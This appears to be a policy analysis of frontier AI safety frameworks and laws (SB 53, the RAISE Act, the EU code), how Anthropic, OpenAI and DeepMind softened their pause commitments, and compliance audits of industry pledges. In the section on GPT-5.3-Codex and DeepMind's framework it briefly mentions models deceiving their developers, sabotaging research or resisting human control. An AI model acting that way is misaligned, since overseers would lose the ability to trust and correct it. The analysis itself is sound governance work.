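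The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. The company decides what to promise on each. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer about to break a promise can therefore lawfully change it first, and the public might not find out for a month.

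The statute is stricter about dishonesty. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In an ordinary deception case, a developer could argue that its customers did not care about biological weapons. That argument would be harder to make under this rule because it does not mention consumers.

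Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped both provisions to answer opponents' objections. A $1 million fine would barely affect a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. Bad publicity would probably hurt it more, and so would other plaintiffs' lawsuits, which a proven breach could strengthen. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so a company that complies with it can still be sued for negligence. It also protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, who would otherwise struggle to learn whether a company had skipped a test.

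### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original bill was not specific enough, and the amendments bring the act closer to California's SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the act now uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Davis Polk notes that large developers must implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks.

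New York's main addition is a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules under the Act, which might eventually let it require more than the existence of a framework. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the frameworks. It also describes an Illinois law, also starting in 2027, that includes the independent audits California dropped. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that on 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

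Companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such risk. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework, following it, sending it to the EU's AI Office and going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that refuse must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that they do.

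| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with systemic risk; the code itself covers only signatories |
| Duty to follow the published framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for signatories |
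| False statements | Forbidden if materially false or misleading, with a good-faith exception | Attorney general can sue over them | Fines for misleading information supplied to regulators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney general only | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
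| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

The New York penalties come from the governor's announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire). In Europe, models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European fine is the only one in the table large enough to worry the biggest developers by itself.

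### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. The original sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic (2023) based loosely on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

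| Promise | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the next level in advance | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Describe safeguards before training or deploying a model that needs them | No fixed list of safeguards for future levels | Unchanged |
| Pause | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | Pause training until ASL-3 security is ready, but may lower safeguards if a competitor lacks them | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Same, and would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
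| Stop states from stealing the most capable models | Make theft expensive for states at ASL-3 | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry | Unchanged |
| Report on risk | Share test results where possible | Publish summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Publish a full risk report every three to six months | Same, and disclose every redaction |

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. The promise was meant to stop the company from improvising. A company that writes its safety standard after building a model has a reason to write one that the model can pass. Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and that the rule would add needless complexity.

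Two months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), issued that month, describes capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but leaves the ASL-4 safeguards for "a future update". Anthropic would have broken the 2023 promise if it had still been in force. The company may have been sincere in citing complexity, since it did replace its levels with separate thresholds for separate dangers, but it removed the promise just before keeping it would have required something difficult.

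The promise to pause mattered more. In 2023 Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that this was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

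A footnote in the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the overall risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act. The main text still contained firm promises, including one to delete a model's weights if the company could not secure them adequately.

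Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the general promise to pause with safety recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic states it "cannot commit to following" alone, and a roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments". It also moved protection against theft by governments from the requirements to the recommendations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the company stopped promising stronger protections for later but did not lower any it already had.

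Two conditional promises to delay remain in an appendix. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay until it has made a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. It must then match those safeguards before going ahead. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met. After dropping its general promise to delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, so a company can still pause without having promised to.

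The new policy also contains firm promises that the old one lacked. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in how the company is run, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as risky. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two roadmap goals. One was to start ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed targets for those projects.

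Later edits strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic let the trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and veto its choice of reviewers. In July the company narrowed circulation of the unredacted reports from all staff with normal security clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

The new definition of "highly capable" may be the most important change, though it is the least conspicuous. The appendix's promises to delay, and the only automatic requirement for outside review, apply to "highly capable" models, so the definition determines when they take effect. In February a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that test with two alternatives. Either the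 company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress Anthropic would expect without it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the second test harder to meet. The pace of progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that the company saw before AI contributed much to research. A model does not qualify if AI's contribution, however large, only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim, but the change also makes the company less likely to have to delay anything. The definition may soon be tested, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

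### A legal document and a voluntary one

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The company then described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, saying it "may serve some regulatory requirements" while other documents cover the rest.

The split is meant to keep SB 53's duty of compliance from applying to the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but it may not work. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it does not say that a company may choose which of its documents counts. California's attorney general could argue that Anthropic has to comply with both. Anthropic could answer that it clearly labelled the policy voluntary and used its own definition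 of catastrophic risk in it. No court has considered the question.

The rule on false statements applies either way, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. The split protects a company that misses a target, but if Anthropic falsely announced that it had met a roadmap goal, calling the goal voluntary would be no defence.

The law also sets a minimum for what the compliance framework must cover. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy no longer mentions radiological and nuclear weapons or cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes those weapons, as well as cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the compliance framework has to address both, though not strictly.

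Separate documents let a company publish ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. They also let it promise as little as possible in the document a state can enforce, while the public reads the more impressive one. SB 53 encourages this because it penalizes a company for breaking a demanding framework but not for writing a weak one. In at least one respect, though, Anthropic's voluntary policy has moved closer to the law. Since July it has required the company to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, much as SB 53 does for documents published under it.

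### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated a model's danger in four areas, after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or below, and could continue developing only those rated high or below. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework around two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that crosses the High threshold now needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, with advice from an internal safety group. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main dangers and added AI's ability to improve itself.

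The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. This exception has the same purpose as Anthropic's 2024 footnote but is more demanding.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. In May 2024 the company wrote that if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model below that level. By February 2025 a pause was only something its response might include. That version also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Google DeepMind might adopt only if others did. Anthropic reorganised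 its policy around the same idea a year later. In the third version of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind also expanded the risks it covered, adding harmful manipulation and giving more attention to models that might resist human control.

All three companies had therefore made some safety promises depend on competitors by April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. This timing counts against the idea that the statute caused the change, but not conclusively, because a stricter California bill, SB 1047, had nearly become law before the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic published its footnote about two weeks after the veto but presumably drafted it earlier, when the company could not have known how the governor would decide.

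### The first alleged breach of SB 53

As of early December 2026, California's attorney general is not known to have sued anyone under SB 53. The closest thing to a test came in February, when The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had treated the model as its first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, at that threshold, the Preparedness Framework called for protections against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the group considered the release a violation of state law.

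OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require those protections only for models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and experts, it said, had found no sign of the second ability, and it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project doubted that the evidence could rule out such independence. The attorney general's office did not say whether it was investigating.

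OpenAI may have correctly interpreted the framework it wrote, but it offered that interpretation to explain a decision it had already made. SB 53 gives the attorney general little help in such a dispute. Its good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its compliance with its framework, so honest intentions alone would not excuse OpenAI if the text clearly required the protections. If the text was unclear, a judge would have to decide what it meant, and OpenAI would have benefited from drafting it loosely.

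The dispute also shows a weakness of "if-then" promises once they have legal force. A developer takes on an expensive duty only if it admits that its model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw a similar problem in its old policy, which gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached the higher levels. A fine makes that incentive somewhat stronger.

### Why the wording became softer

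The argument that legal exposure explains the change rests mainly on timing. Anthropic separated its legal framework from its voluntary one in December 2025, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February. The Financial Times also reported in December 2025 that the company had hired lawyers to prepare for a possible share offering. A company preparing a prospectus has good reason to remove promises it might not keep, because it faces strict liability for false statements in that document.

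Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus fits this explanation, since thezvi read it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. In the prospectus, Anthropic discloses a decision to delay training but does not promise to make similar ones. If the February rewrite had not replaced the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to tell investors that it might stop training its main product, and then answer to them if it kept training anyway.

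But some of the evidence points the other way. Anthropic supported SB 53, including the duty to comply with one's own framework, when many industry groups opposed the bill or asked for changes. Before the law existed, it had already dropped its promise to define ASL-4. It also added a deadline for risk reports, a minimum number of employees who must see them and a public list of goals to be graded on. A company that mainly feared courts would hardly have added these, because courts do not treat such specific statements as puffery. Anthropic can keep these promises whatever its competitors do, which suggests that its lawyers and its safety staff could both have liked them.

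When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it emphasised competition as the reason. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. It added that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest protections alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had found that security good enough to stop attacks by the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need the government's help.

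Anthropic would probably have cited competition whatever its real motive, but the structure of its new policy supports that explanation. The company could have deleted the whole promise to pause. Instead, it kept a duty to delay when competitors give it no reason to hurry, because they are either far behind or equally careful. The parallel changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that the same pressure affected the whole industry. However, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was responding to what competitors might do, not to a position it had already lost by keeping the promise.

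Anthropic also claimed to have learned from experience. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but they often did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because newer models had appeared by the time it ended. Lessons like these plausibly explain why Anthropic dropped some fixed testing rules in October 2024, such as a required evaluation every three months, which it said had left too little time for thorough work.

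Learning does less to explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous could justify a wider safety margin as easily as a weaker promise, and the 2023 policy had included such a margin. When Anthropic could not rule out the danger, it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and it found that it could build them at a reasonable cost. It gave up the promise because it expected the next set of protections to be much harder to build.

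Competition therefore seems to best explain the loss of the promise to pause, while learning seems to best explain many of the changes to the tests. Legal exposure best explains the form of the new documents, with one text for regulators, another for the public, and careful labels that distinguish commitments from goals. It may also have influenced the substance, but it is not possible to tell how much from the versions alone.

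Williams and Freund first viewed Anthropic's rewrite unfavourably but came to think better of it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. If they are right, the softer wording reduced safety less than it appears to, though they also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises and not the new reports. A company that admits to a high risk in a risk report and then justifies going ahead may avoid the attention, and possibly the lawsuit, that a broken promise would have brought.

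The documents show what a company changed, when, and the reason it gave. They are poor evidence of motive, because companies write their explanations partly for regulators and potential plaintiffs. If a lawyer advised Anthropic to drop the pause, that advice would not appear in a changelog, and legal privilege would usually protect it even in discovery. SB 53 requires companies to justify changes, but this may not reveal much more about motive, since a misleading justification could itself break the law and companies will probably have lawyers check every word.

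Comparing developers just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would be more informative. Both groups face the same competitors, but only the larger ones have a duty to follow a framework. If legal exposure is causing developers to soften their frameworks, those above the threshold should weaken theirs more. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and it might be inconclusive, since only 12 companies were known to have published frameworks by early 2026.

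## Compliance audits: how far developers keep their pledges, and why

A company can weaken a pledge and follow the weaker version, or leave a strict pledge unchanged and ignore it, so checking compliance requires comparing the text with the company's conduct. Researchers and campaign groups have done this for the White House and Seoul commitments, and one institute regularly grades developers' overall safety practice. All of these assessments depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

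### The White House commitments

The most detailed audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories to the 2023 promises, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the official text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

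The audit produced 480 scores. Two researchers scored each item independently and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

The team accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and limits). They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

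The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight promises varied even more:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got the points by default |
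| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities; five published safety evaluations |
| Research harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
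| Build AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The paper's abstract gives 17% for the last promise. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has full marks in the score tables but is listed in the text as scoring zero.

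Two of Anthropic's scores show that the audit rewards explicit statements. Anthropic got the point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme among its security measures. It did not get the point for limiting access to model weights, though it may well have limited access, because the policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically stating that they restricted access to the weights. One more sentence might have earned the point, but a cautious lawyer might have deleted it because it would also have given a plaintiff a specific claim to test in court.

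A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything. Companies might even be sensible not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since the description could help a thief. Scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

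The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's extra two months probably mattered little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. This would be a selection effect, meaning that early and late joiners differed before they joined. It is plausible because the first seven had negotiated the text and could steer it towards things they already did. Some later signatories mostly did not build their own models and had few weights to protect.

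Members of the Frontier Model Forum also did much better, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. But the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored only 37%, so the effect of membership can't be separated from that of signing early. Members also automatically got two of the 30 points for sharing information through the Forum, which could account for up to 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

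None of these figures shows that the promises changed what companies did, since a company that had already planned to run a bug bounty scored the same as one that started it because of its White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they did differently as a result of signing.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which is easy to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, apparently compiled around the deadline, lists 11 organisations that had published one, though xAI's was only a draft. Seven had published nothing, including Mistral, Nvidia and Inflection. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR listed both separately.

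Little changed over the following months. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had still not published a framework by November 2025. Two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai), had still not done so by June 2026. A company that hasn't published a framework may still have an internal policy. Mistral, for instance, has to write a framework for regulators because it signed the EU code. But the signatories pledged in Seoul to publish their frameworks, so keeping one private still breaches the pledge.

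The Midas Project (2025) checked the original 16 signatories against every component of the pledge, not just publishing a framework, and found that most fell short. These included Meta and xAI, which METR counted as having published frameworks. The two results are compatible, since a company can publish a framework that omits the thresholds or procedures it promised to include.

Even a complete framework may be too vague to audit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

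Auditors have largely not tested the strictest Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. To do so, they would need the company's test results and a threshold clear enough to apply. The closest attempt is The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which became a dispute over what OpenAI's framework meant.

### The AI Safety Index

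The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded.

Anthropic came first in the index with a C+, and three companies failed. All seven companies in the table below signed the Seoul commitments, and the first four listed also signed the White House commitments. Index scores range from 0 to 4.3. The previous edition's scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

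| Company | White House study | Published a framework, as promised at Seoul | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
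| Mistral | Did not sign | No | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The index also covers Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47), which signed neither set of commitments.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, which supports that reading. The overall scores support it less, because the three leaders' scores hardly moved. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C was a drop of 0.03, which could easily come from the two indicators the institute added or the new member of its panel.

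The index is also not strictly a compliance audit. The experts judged companies against the experts' own view of good practice, so a developer could keep every promise and still fail. After coming last, Mistral made a similar objection, that the criteria don't suit developers that let users download and modify their models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

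The index describes Anthropic's framework under the Seoul commitments as published and "substantially implemented", but this assessment comes from Anthropic's own survey answer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It did not try to grade companies' protection of model weights, the promise with the lowest average score in the White House study, because companies disclose so little about it.

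### Anthropic's account of itself

Some companies publish accounts of how they are keeping their pledges, and these can be misleading. Meta claimed to have met the White House pledge on sharing information by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic's tracking page as an example for others because it matched the company's actions to its pledges, without accepting that those actions were enough.

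On the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes its practices under headings such as risk assessment and cybersecurity, and names the pledges each relates to. It often names the Seoul commitments but does not link any particular practice to the 2023 White House commitments, which makes the page harder to compare with the White House study.

Anthropic and the outside experts differ most over independent checks. The company lists testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes and by METR, and describes its risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". An expert on the index's panel wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". These accounts can both be accurate, because the outside organisations tested models, whereas an auditor would check whether Anthropic's own tests were sound and whether it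 had followed its procedures. The risk reports can be reviewed externally, but under the current policy a review is automatic only for models that count as "highly capable".

The page is less informative about the promises Anthropic has dropped. It describes the company's February 2026 policy update as a change "to reflect our current understanding of AI", but does not mention that the update removed the general promise to pause. A self-report organised around current practices can be accurate and still omit promises the company no longer makes. Anthropic did explain this change at length in the policy itself. The experts on the index's panel regarded the removal as a serious retreat, and one thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

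### Why companies keep some pledges and break others

Cost is the most obvious explanation for broken pledges. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

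OpenAI could argue that it has until July 2027 to supply the rest to other safety researchers, since the promise did not set a yearly amount. But if the reports are right, it was not keeping the promise in any ordinary sense. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips for its products, so competition for chips very probably mattered. The case doesn't isolate that effect, though, because outsiders also could not see how OpenAI allocated its chips. The promise also covered a fixed amount, which became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew, so if competition for chips were the whole explanation, the promise should have become easier to keep.

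Disputes over late or missing safety reports suggest that a promise is only somewhat harder to break when outsiders can easily check it. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a model card only about three weeks later, and critics considered the card thin. Google said the first release was experimental. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI, which had never signed the White House commitments, took about six weeks to publish a model card for Grok 4 that summer.

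Anyone could see that these reports were missing, and Google and xAI eventually published theirs, but only after releasing the models. A safety report is most useful before release. The White House promise set no deadline and covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, so the companies could argue that they had not broken it. Visibility may have helped get the reports published, but Google had always intended to publish one, and all three companies were competing to release models quickly. Cost and visibility explain the record on bug bounties even less well. The promise to offer bounties was among the worst kept, although they cost little compared with a fifth of a company's chips and work only if outsiders know about them.

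The White House study offers a cleaner test of whether companies keep the promises that help them win customers. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Both disclosures fall under the same promise, and a company can publish them in the same document, where anyone can check them. The main difference is that reporting capabilities helps sell the product. This is probably the best evidence for any of these explanations, but it is imperfect because a safety evaluation also costs more than describing a model's features, and bad results could later help a plaintiff.

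Staff can expose a broken pledge that outsiders would not discover, as Leike did. His resignation did not get OpenAI to keep its promise of computing power. But when journalists revealed that same month that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing their shares in the company, it said within days that it would not enforce those terms. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* noted that OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the press reports.

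The comparison suggests that staff pressure works better when the company has to give up little to fix the problem. OpenAI lost little by releasing former employees from a contract, but keeping its promise to Leike's team would have meant taking chips away from other teams. Press coverage accompanied the staff pressure in both cases, so neither shows what employees could achieve alone. A published policy also does not guarantee good treatment. In the 2026 index, experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies.

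Competitors' conduct has clearly influenced the promises to pause, since several companies made those promises conditional on it. One expert on the index's panel objected that developers now excuse one another from strict safeguards, which encourages a race to the bottom. The conditions are direct evidence that companies worry about competition, but not that a competitor caused any particular breach. In a clear counterexample, Anthropic kept its limits on military use in February 2026 even though OpenAI was ready to take the business.

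Investors' influence on a particular decision has rarely been visible. The clearest example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI had promised that its nonprofit board would put humanity's interests ahead of investors' profits. The board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The episode made the promise look weak, but the investors' influence is hard to separate from that of employees, because more than 700 of roughly 770 had threatened to resign and many of them owned shares. The board had also not accused Altman of breaking a specific safety pledge.

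Expected regulation seems to have made safety frameworks more detailed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller ones as American and European legal deadlines approached. All five had published their first frameworks by about February 2025, seven months before the governor signed SB 53, so that law cannot explain why they began. They had the Seoul deadline to meet and may also have expected future laws. The timing of the later improvements fits the legal deadlines better, but the companies' models also became much more dangerous over the same period, which would have justified fuller frameworks anyway.

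SB 53 also makes it possible to test the effect of a legal duty. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. If reports that used to come out weeks late now come out on time, and the change is greater for models the statute covers than for others, the legal duty would be the most likely cause.

### What the audits cannot show about lawsuits

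No audit found so far measures how litigation affects compliance. The White House study stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, when few suits over AI safety promises had been filed. The 2026 index stopped collecting evidence two days after Florida sued OpenAI, and before the subscribers' antitrust case and the eight other states' suits.

The index scores show no sign of an effect from litigation either way. Families had sued OpenAI several times by the end of 2025, and its score changed afterward by almost as little as Anthropic's. But the score averages 37 indicators, so it would probably not reveal a change in one kind of promise, such as protections for teenagers, where the suits seem to have had the most influence.

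The index is also a flawed test of litigation's effects because its experts cited the Raines' suit and the suits over Character.AI as evidence of harm when they graded OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A suit can therefore lower a developer's grade directly, even if the developer responds by keeping its promises more carefully. A fair test would leave the suits out of the score and track individual promises before and after a suit, at the company sued and at similar companies that had not been sued. It would also need evidence from inside the companies, because a developer that fears a lawsuit may keep its promises but publish less about how it does so, which would look like worse compliance in an audit of public documents.

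## Models and experiments: when a legal threat strengthens a promise

The audits could not isolate the effect of lawsuits because too much else was changing. A model can isolate it by holding everything else fixed, but its results depend on assumptions about why people keep promises and how they react to penalties. Economists have tested some of these assumptions in experiments.

### A model of one firm

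Suppose a firm is deciding whether to promise a safety precaution, such as a costly test before each release. The pledge is worth b to the firm, because it wins trust from customers, staff or governments. The precaution costs c. If the firm makes the pledge and then skips the precaution, outsiders find out with probability p, and the firm loses r in reputation and L in legal liability. It has three main options:

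- make no pledge and skip the precaution, for a payoff of 0;
- make the pledge and keep it, for b − c;
- make the pledge and break it, for b − p(r + L).

In the table, the precaution costs 10, the chance of discovery is 0.5 and the loss of reputation is 8.

| Case | Value of the pledge | Liability | No pledge | Pledge and keep | Pledge and break | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
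| 1 | 6 | None | 0 | −4 | 2 | Pledges and breaks |
| 2 | 6 | 20 for breaking a pledge | 0 | −4 | −8 | Makes no pledge |
| 3 | 12 | 20 for breaking a pledge | 0 | 2 | −2 | Pledges and keeps |
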